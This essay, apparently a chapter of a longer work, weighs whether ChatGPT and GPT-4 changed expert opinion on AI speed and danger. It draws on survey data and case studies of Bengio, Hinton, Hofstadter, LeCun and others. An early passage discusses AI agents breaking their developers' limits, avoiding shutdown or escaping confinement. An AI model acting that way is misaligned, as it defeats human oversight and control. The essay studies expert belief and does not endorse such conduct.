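A score of 1 on RE-Bench, a benchmark designed by the evaluation group METR, means performance equal to a human expert's. In 2023, the main reason to doubt the speed claim was that language models might stall soon after GPT-4. They had not stalled by the end of 2025, which favours the claim.

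It is hard to quantify the strength of this evidence. Almost all the forecasters already accepted the claim, with 90% expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2040, so their accuracy doesn't show what a sceptic would have predicted. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Some people, such as Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, expect decades more work because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real research.

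Revenue is a useful check on that doubt because customers don't pay for test scores. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

On danger, forecasters in the survey predicted the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had raised its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy from low to medium, and its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. The forecasters had given that last change only a 30% chance. These ratings show that AI could do more damage in the wrong hands. They are weaker evidence that people will lose control of it, though the autonomy rating is the most relevant, since it covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. Similarly, measurements of how long a task an AI agent can finish alone are mainly evidence about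 the speed of AI progress, and they bear on danger mostly because that speed does.

Incidents in which an autonomous agent breaks the limits its developers set are different because they are failures of control. An agent can run programs and reach other people's computers, while Bing could only write unpleasant sentences. Such an incident is stronger evidence for the danger claim the harder the developers tried to prevent it. If they left a test environment open by mistake, the incident is about as likely whether or not advanced AI can be controlled, as with Bing's missing training. But an agent is much more likely to escape after its developers trained and confined it as well as they knew how if the danger claim is true.

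## Surveys and forecasts before and after the event

The argument for discounting the experts' agreement assumes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed their minds. For a single expert, the only evidence of this is usually that person's own account. A large group is easier to check because one team asked AI researchers almost the same questions in the summer before ChatGPT and again in the autumn after GPT-4. The answers support the assumption for views on how fast AI is progressing, but not for views on how dangerous it is.

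### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the first of the two surveys, which closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, reused nearly all the questions from its 2016 survey. The next survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, nearly seven months after GPT-4 came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of both.

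For the 2022 survey, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. For the 2023 survey, the team added four venues and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

The researchers defined human-level AI, which they called "high-level machine intelligence", as machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and the other half gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A smaller group was asked about "full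 automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, year with a 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, year with a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, year with a 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
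| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share of people giving that outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Share who want more priority for AI safety research | 68% | 70% |

### A thirteen-year move on speed

Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved by thirteen years in about fourteen months. (Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning shifted the figure.)

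The speed claim is about 2043, so we can estimate the average researcher's belief in it by drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates. That gives about 28% in 2022 and 42% in 2023, so the odds rose by a factor of 1.9. Someone who already knew about GPT-3 and PaLM could reasonably have given GPT-4 a likelihood ratio of about 2, so researchers as a group seem to have updated about as much as the evidence warranted. The close match is partly luck, because both numbers are rough, but it counts against the idea that the whole field overreacted.

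Respondents gave much lower probabilities when asked about occupations. In 2023 they saw a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, which implies about a 13% chance by 2043. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two questions should have had similar answers. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are about seventy years apart. The 50% date for occupations fell by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, but by only twenty years compared with 2016, because it had moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey.

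Respondents in both years also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average these estimates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had worked out task by task what GPT-4 implied, we might expect bigger changes, although estimates for tasks only a few years away have less room to move. The pattern looks more like a general feeling that AI was arriving sooner, which is still a change of view but suggests that many of the 2,778 respondents hadn't analysed the event very closely.

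### Other explanations for the move

The two surveys had different respondents, so either chance or a change in the mix of people could have moved the average. Chance is unlikely, because among the respondents who named years, a difference this large would turn up about once in ten thousand times if opinion hadn't changed. The four extra venues don't seem to matter much either, since the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

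A change in where respondents came from is a more serious concern. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence eleven years earlier than everyone else did. But even if nobody in the 2022 sample had been from Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had been, that would account for only eleven of the thirteen years.

The wording of the question strongly affects the forecast. In 2023, people who named a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave chances for fixed periods put it 34 years away. But the team split respondents evenly between the two forms in both surveys, so the wording can't explain the change from 2022 to 2023. Even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

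The remaining possible causes are other events between the two surveys. Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots, and the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. Two surveys can't separate all of these causes, but they can partly test the influence of the letters, because the letters were mainly about danger and the extinction statement didn't mention timing at all. If researchers had simply been following the famous signatories, their estimates of danger should have risen too.

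### No such move on danger

Estimates of danger did not rise. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least 10% dropped from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that drop is more than four times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation for it too. The probability given to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so researchers hadn't simply become more optimistic.

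Some respondents also answered a direct question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. One version covered AI advances in general, and its median answer was 5% in both years. Another covered only cases in which humans are unable to control the AI, and its median was 10% in both years. The second kind of catastrophe is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but this inconsistency should still make us wary of reading much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

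If we again put the chance of catastrophe at 20% with early arrival and 10% without it, the event should have raised these numbers only slightly. Raising the chance of early arrival from 28% to 42% increases the risk from 12.8% to 14.2%, a change too small to show up in a survey where people tend to give round numbers. The unchanged medians are consistent with the view that GPT-4's abilities were weak evidence of danger, but they make it unlikely that the event alarmed AI researchers in general as much as it alarmed Hinton.

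An average also doesn't show whether some researchers became much more worried while as many others relaxed. Finding out would have required questioning the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to people who had answered in 2016, apparently for the first time in this field. Nobody did this for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so their results don't show how many individuals changed their minds about danger, only that those who became more worried didn't clearly outnumber those who became less worried.

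The share of researchers who thought that concern about future AI risks was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research also changed little, from 59% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Researchers were no more persuaded by the argument that AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and make progress at least ten times faster. In both years, the median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly right.

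Grace and colleagues mention a July 2023 Harvard poll of American voters in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who hadn't. People who like new technology are probably keener to try it, so we can't conclude that using a chatbot reassures people. But the poll doesn't support the idea that seeing ChatGPT was enough to frighten someone.

So the discounting argument applies much better to researchers' agreement on speed than to their agreement on danger. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, nearly half of the researchers surveyed gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. They couldn't have been reacting to ChatGPT, so the weight of their opinion isn't limited by what ChatGPT and GPT-4 can show. But they may have formed that opinion from the same few arguments, which would also limit its weight.

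The NLP Community Metasurvey, also from 2022, provides a second baseline. It covered researchers in computational linguistics, the field closest to ChatGPT, and 36% of those who answered agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". This shows how common serious concern already was among language specialists, though respondents could have taken "plausibly" to mean any probability from 1% upwards. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, so the true share could be quite different.

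### Support for caution came earlier

The AI Impacts surveys had no direct question about government action, but two of their questions were close to the policy claim. One was whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. The share who said yes rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and to 70% in 2023.

The other question, new in 2023, asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", seven months after the pause letter. Many people had signed the letter, but nobody could tell from the signatures how many researchers did not support a pause.

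### Who answers a survey about AI

Five in six recipients of the 2023 survey didn't answer it. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

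To guard against response bias, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague, paid people to take part and looked for signs that particular groups were not responding. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. But respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, so if they were also more likely to respond, the survey exaggerates the field's concern.

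This bias matters more for the level of concern than for the change, because it would have had to change between the surveys to produce a false change in the results. The publicity of 2023 could have changed it by making worried researchers keener to answer, but then measured concern should have gone up. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, helped pay for the survey, but a funder's wish for alarming results would not explain the fall from 48% to 38%.

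### Forecasters who moved before ChatGPT

People who follow AI progress closely seem to have changed their forecasts sooner than the researchers did. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website where people can revise their forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. That drop could easily be a response to GPT-4 and its successors, but according to one account of the site's history, the date began falling around the start of 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT. If that is right, ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have sped up the fall but can't have started it.

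Ajeya Cotra's forecasts fit that account. In August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, she moved the date by which she saw a 50% chance of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. That shift is nearly as large as the researchers' thirteen years. For forecasters like her, the discounting argument applies only to any further change after November 2022.

When AI Impacts surveyed researchers that same summer, their 50% date had hardly moved since 2016, probably because most of them hadn't thought much about the question. Even in 2023, fewer than 8% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many researchers may have learned from ChatGPT what the more attentive forecasters had worked out from earlier models. If so, their change of view adds little to what those forecasters already knew.

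Metaculus forecasters shouldn't count as separate sources either. They can see the site's current median before they enter their own number, so one forecaster's opinion can directly influence another's. The site is better for dating a shift in opinion than for counting how many people changed their minds independently.

### A tournament on extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides another baseline. Forecasters and specialists in the tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Some of the forecasters were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

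| Group | Participants | Median chance of extinction from AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | part of a group of 59 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | part of the same 59 | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

These numbers are lower than those from the AI Impacts surveys partly because the tournament counted only extinction, while the surveys' direct questions also included permanent disempowerment. Before ChatGPT, when both groups had much the same public evidence, the AI experts' estimates already differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of about eight.

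A follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some participants could have answered before ChatGPT's release and others after two months of using it. All of them answered before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The pooled answers can't be treated as entirely before or entirely after ChatGPT's release. The groups were also so small that the survey could have missed even a real doubling of concern among the AI experts.

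The tournament's organizers also tested how much wording affected college graduates' answers. When the question listed the odds of some very unlikely events as examples, the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower. Specialists may be less affected by wording. Still, no change in opinion between 2022 and 2023 was close to that large, so comparing two surveys that used different questions is nearly useless.

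### Later rounds

A fourth AI Impacts survey allows another comparison using the same questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results, which came out in September 2026 and are based on answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 of those who replied had been correctly invited.

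The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for full automation of labour had moved from 2116 to 2098. By the end of 2024, the average researcher thought the speed claim slightly more likely than not. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were no longer news by October 2023, so later systems are a more plausible explanation for this second move. If so, the move adds some separate evidence, although those systems came from the same line of research.

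The median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. A small shift in answers can produce this doubling, so it need not reflect the alarm that was missing in 2023. In that year, 47% of the people who answered this version of the question gave at least 10%, so a few more in every hundred doing so would move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions, the share giving at least 10% was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

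Concern grew modestly, and mostly after October 2023. Support for a "much slower" pace also grew late, from 5% to 9%. The rise in concern could be a delayed reaction to ChatGPT, but that would be odd, because researchers had lived with the system for almost a year without becoming more worried.

The wording of a survey question about AI risk affects the answers as much as its timing does. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

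The 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Their researchers are the most likely to have private evidence from unreleased models, so having fewer of them makes the survey a better measure of how experts read public evidence. But we can't use it to find out what the companies' own researchers knew.

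The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In a 2025 round, the median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. But the experts disagreed widely on specifics. A quarter of them gave AI about an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

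The Institute also compared the panel with the general public. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI could be assisting with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. But the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

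Forecasters' record so far suggests that AI may advance faster than they expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and mostly only the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This doesn't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk is wrong, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the same way. But if they gave such a low figure partly because they expected AI to advance slowly, they now have a reason to raise it.

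## Who changed their minds, who did not, and why

The surveys suggest that AI researchers as a group came to expect human-level AI sooner, but they don't show why any particular person changed. Four questions help to test premise 1 of the discounting argument, that the event changed the experts' views, on one person at a time:

1. Did the change follow the event?
2. What reasons did the person give?
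3. What did the person already know or believe?
4. Would the view have changed without the event?

The fourth question matters most, but nobody can answer it with certainty. The third helps answer it, because someone who already knew of similar systems, or was moving toward the same conclusion for other reasons, might well have changed their mind anyway.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives the most detailed account of a change of mind, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read the argument for the danger claim years earlier in a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of very capable machines whose behaviour didn't match human intentions. Bengio understood the argument but carried on with his work. He thought human-level AI was "decades to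 centuries away", and so different from current systems that it would be hard to design safety measures for it yet.

When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures, found questions that made it incoherent, and concluded that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. But within a month or two it had impressed him. It had more or less mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the computing power, the data and the length of training. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

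His views clearly changed after the event, and we know this from what he said at the time rather than from his later memory. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes his statement of 5 April 2023, in which he described an "unexpected acceleration" and said he probably wouldn't have signed a letter like the pause letter a year earlier.

The size of Bengio's change is harder to explain. Even if "decades to centuries" is read generously, as a one-in-three chance of human-level AI within twenty years, moving to 90% means raising the odds from 1:2 to 9:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 18. For a specialist who knew about earlier models, GPT-4 provided a ratio of only about 2. So either Bengio overreacted or something else also influenced him.

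One candidate he mentions is a new way to train large networks, which he had been working on for more than two years and thought might supply the missing reasoning. If GPT-4 had brought the rest of the problem closer to a solution, and he had a promising approach to what remained, a short timeline made more sense. Ordinary ChatGPT users did not have this evidence, but it deserves some scepticism because it was also a scientist's hope for his own unfinished project.

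His view of the danger changed more gradually. In early May, AI Business quoted him saying that he saw no solid argument against risks as large as Hinton feared, but also that "Excessive fear can be paralyzing". He credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge that month with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a person would have to talk non-stop for six and a half years to convey one gigabyte.

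Bengio was also struck by AutoGPT, an experimental program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to pursue goals on the internet. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to control such an agent.

Bengio's alarm therefore came from both a shared idea and ChatGPT. Russell had given him a reason to fear human-level AI, and ChatGPT convinced him that it was close. Without an argument like Russell's, he might have taken the news as a triumph, since he had been trying to build human-level AI.

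### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton cited GPT-4 when he left Google. AI Business reports that he told people to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and "propagate forwards". But in other interviews he gave more credit to two things he came across while working at Google.

One reason Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind was PaLM, Google's language model. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and "That shocked me." He had long used jokes to test for real understanding, according to a later podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, and Google had chatbots that could pass the test before OpenAI did. Google published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, but outsiders couldn't try their own. The economist Joshua Gans pointed out in 2023 that Hinton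 had "seen the Google stuff we haven't seen".

The other was his own research on analog hardware. A digital computer stores a neural network's connection strengths as exact numbers, so thousands of machines can run identical copies. An analog computer works with physical quantities such as voltages and can use much less power, but no two machines are exactly alike, so what one has learned won't simply run on another. In November 2022 Hinton proposed a learning method called Forward-Forward. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), one advantage of the method was that it could use very low-power analog hardware. In an interview quoted in nbaradar's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he was trying to design analog language models when he "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital".

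Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different data and then average the changes to their connection strengths, so every copy gains from what the others learned. He concluded that digital computation is probably far better than the brain at acquiring knowledge. This overturned an assumption he had held for nearly his whole career. CEOInterviews quotes him as having "always believed" that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter.

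GPT-4 gave Hinton a further reason to think so. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most one trillion, yet he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. In a talk the same week, he said it knew a thousand times more (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He took this as a sign that the models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. That doesn't follow directly, because the models had also read vastly more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Hinton replied to the charge that they learn slowly by saying that, once trained, they can pick up a new task from a few examples.

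In The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a podcast transcript, Geoffrey Hinton says that things changed "for the general population when ChatGPT came out", but that his own view changed when he realised what digital intelligence could do. In another transcript from The Singju Post, he says he became nervous about this at the beginning of 2023. His change of mind therefore came soon after ChatGPT's release, but the main reason he gives for it doesn't depend on ChatGPT.

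The argument about copying does not easily explain Hinton's sudden change of mind by itself, because software has always been easy to copy and he had worked with computers for fifty years. Copying is alarming only when the thing being copied is impressive, so he also needed evidence that language models worked well. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* cites in its summary both the rapid advances in models like ChatGPT and PaLM and the advantages of digital copying.

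Hinton would probably have become worried even if OpenAI had released nothing, since PaLM already existed and his analog research was under way. The discounting argument therefore applies to only part of his change of mind. But PaLM gave him little independent evidence, because it was a language model built by similar methods and at around the same time as GPT-4. If such models make people overestimate how close human-level AI is, PaLM would have misled him much as GPT-4 misled others.

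Hinton changed his mind before he announced it. He told The Spectator in May that he had been unable to sleep for months. He said he left Google because he found technical work harder at 75, because his praise of the company would be more credible from outside, and because "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organization". *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that he couldn't discuss safety freely while Google paid him. He hadn't signed the pause letter in March because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies before he resigned.

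Geoffrey Hinton's probabilities deserve less weight than the direction in which he changed his mind. When The Spectator pressed him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said 50%, reasoning that this is the number to give when there are two possibilities and you understand very little. By 2025 he often said 10% to 20%, and called it a gut feeling. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said that a year earlier he had guessed there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. His new guess was 4 to 19 years, so he had subtracted the year that had passed.

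### Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and self-reference. He had publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, so people took notice when he said on a June 2023 podcast that AI terrified him. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces part of the interview. He feared that AI would soon leave humanity behind, perhaps in 5 years, perhaps in 20, though he admitted he had no way of knowing. He was unsure whether AI would destroy humanity, but thought it "certainly conceivable".

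Hofstadter explained some of his reasoning to the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*. In his view, symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. A program he wrote in the 1960s put words together at random, so its sentences had no meaning. ChatGPT's words track the world much of the time, although he had seen it claim to prove that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He argued that meaning implies ideas, and that ideas imply thinking.

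Hofstadter's interpretation of conversations with ChatGPT depended on a theory of meaning he had worked out decades earlier. Someone who thinks that meaning requires a body, or an intention to communicate, could read the same conversations and find no thinking in them.

Some of Douglas Hofstadter's alarm was much older than ChatGPT. The advances he lists include Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, programs that beat the best Go players, and machine translation. In 2014 he told about twenty Google engineers that he was terrified. He mainly feared then that creativity and intelligence would turn out to be easy to mechanise, which would diminish human beings without necessarily endangering them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 can explain why he later came to think machines might overtake people within years, but they cannot explain this earlier fear. He had also watched an interview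 in which Hinton expressed regret about his life's work, so some of his alarm may have come from Hinton.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, was also at that 2014 meeting. She shared much of his background and had access to the same chatbots, but she didn't share his alarm. In June 2023 she and LeCun publicly debated Bengio in Toronto, arguing that AI research was not an existential threat.

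Her reasons also predate the event. In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she argued that success at narrow tasks is not necessarily a step towards general intelligence, and that words like "understand" lead people to overestimate programs. These views gave her reason to doubt that GPT-4's exam scores meant what they would mean for a person. In 2019 she had also responded to Russell's book, objecting that a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would surely understand what people wanted from it. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people want and still not act on it. GPT-4 did little to settle that disagreement, because it could describe human wishes very well but had almost no power to act against them.

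### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun already knew about Meta's language models, so ChatGPT gave him little new information. He had also published a paper in June 2022 proposing a different kind of AI, which would learn a model of the world and use it to plan. If he was right that predicting text isn't enough for human-level AI, a better text predictor was only weak evidence that human-level AI was near.

LeCun rejects the danger claim for a separate reason. He told MIT Technology Review, according to AI Business, that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate others, and that politics and business offer plenty of examples. In The Singju Post's 2025 transcript, Hinton says LeCun thinks people will always be in control because they will build AI to be obedient. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether a machine with no built-in desire for power would seek it anyway as a means to its other goals.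 A chatbot that answers questions provides hardly any evidence about that, so it's not surprising that GPT-4 didn't change LeCun's mind.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, was unmoved for a different reason. When Hinton said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that neural networks finally worked well, Marcus objected in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that they "still cannot be trusted", make random mistakes and have no grounding in fact. He conceded that generative AI worked better than most people had expected. But he also signed the pause letter and urged the US Senate to regulate AI. He regarded unreliable systems used by millions of people as a hazard in themselves, so ChatGPT's errors could lead him both to doubt claims about the speed of AI progress and to support regulation.

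Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had been chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, knew Google's AI work first-hand but did not agree with Hinton. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes a discussion between Hinton and Li, who called his warnings about extinction "an interesting thought experiment". She had become anxious about AI in 2018, when news broke that a company had used Facebook data to target voters.

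Subtracting these dissenters from the people who changed their minds would not give the surplus of yes readings, because all of them are famous, partly for the positions they took, and so are not a representative sample of the field. Language models had not stalled by the end of 2025, which weakens the doubts of LeCun, Mitchell and Marcus about the speed of progress but has much less bearing on LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.

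### People who were already worried

ChatGPT can't have caused the view in Russell's 2019 book. Instead, the book influenced how Bengio interpreted ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky, too, clearly expected disaster before ChatGPT. Gans quotes his 2023 essay, in which he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Yudkowsky had already set out his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. In the 2023 essay he complained that AI systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", but that is true of every large neural network, including GPT-3 as well as GPT-4. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave him a much larger audience and may have changed his timeline, but it was not why he expected disaster.

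In August 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, Cotra had already brought her forecast of transformative AI forward by about ten years, so her case gives some idea of what would have happened without them. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought AI capable of automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, which was a lower bar than she had used before. Another was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale, without any major exception.

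This doesn't show that Bengio would have changed his view without ChatGPT. He had access to much of the same evidence as Cotra, and ChatGPT's command of language still surprised him.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The US export controls of October 2022, which also came before ChatGPT, covered supercomputers and chip-making equipment as well as advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department said that China was using these technologies to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

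Officials imposed the controls because they judged that computing power mattered for military strength and that China should have less of it. They could believe this without having a view on whether human-level AI would arrive within twenty years, because AI far below human level can help to aim missiles or search surveillance footage. The controls were not based on a fear that AI might escape human control either. If officials had feared the technology itself, they would probably have limited how large a system an American company could train, and the controls set no such limit.

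At most, the controls are evidence that officials already thought advanced computing would help decide which country led in AI. A historian could reasonably list them among the causes of later AI policy, but they shouldn't count as another expert opinion for the speed or danger claim.

### How far to trust the reasons people give

Much of this evidence consists of people explaining their own changes of mind. Hinton's explanations vary between interviews. In May 2023 he cited GPT-4 to one newspaper and PaLM to a magazine, and by 2025 he was presenting ChatGPT as the turning point for other people. These accounts can all be true, but they differ in how much credit they give to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is what we need to know. They may differ because scientists prefer to remember being persuaded by their own research, or because journalists prefer to emphasise a product that readers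 have heard of.

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, before Hinton's talk in Cambridge and, by his own account, before he began reading more about AI safety. Neither the talk nor the reading can have caused him to sign, although both may have strengthened his concern afterwards. Someone who has already taken a public position may also read to justify it, and Bengio admits that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking.

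Hinton's research also supports his claim that he concluded around the start of 2023 that digital computation was far better. In November 2022 he was still working on more brain-like learning for analog hardware, which would be a puzzling choice if he had already reached that conclusion.

Self-interest could have biased researchers in either direction, so we can't simply adjust for it or use it to tell whose argument is correct. Bengio describes how painful it was to consider that his life's work might do harm, and he thinks people tend to avoid such thoughts. This makes his own change of mind more credible and could help explain why other deep learning pioneers didn't change theirs. But a famous scientist who warns of catastrophe also gets attention and can feel that he is doing something important. Meta paid LeCun's salary, and Google paid Hinton's until he resigned.

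People may also understate how much they influenced each other, since few would explain a change of view by saying that a friend had changed first. Bengio openly credits Hinton. Hinton told The Spectator that he regularly talked to his former student Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was "quite concerned".

### What the event could not do alone

With those cautions, this table gives tentative answers to the fourth question for the three people who changed their public positions.

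| Person | Would they have expected human-level AI so soon without the event? | Would they have feared catastrophe without the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Probably not in 2023 | Probably not in 2023, since Russell's argument had not been enough |
| Hinton | Probably, because of PaLM, though perhaps later | Probably, because of PaLM and his work on analog hardware |
| Hofstadter | Perhaps later, since earlier advances had already shaken him | Unclear, because his earlier fear was mainly about human dignity |

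ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not enough to change anyone's mind without particular prior beliefs. Mitchell and Marcus could use the same chatbots as Hofstadter, and LeCun knew at least as much about language models as Bengio did, so something other than the systems must explain their different reactions. Bengio already had Russell's argument, Hinton had his test of whether a system could explain a joke, and Hofstadter had a theory of when symbols have meaning.

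Premise 1 therefore holds best for Bengio's change of mind about speed. There, the ceiling limits what his opinion can add, except for whatever he learned from his own research. The premise holds only partly for Hinton. It describes neither man's change of mind about danger well, because each needed an argument about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. Their agreement on danger depends heavily on how good those arguments are, and Bengio took one of his from Hinton.

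## Shared ideas, shared funding and new willingness to speak

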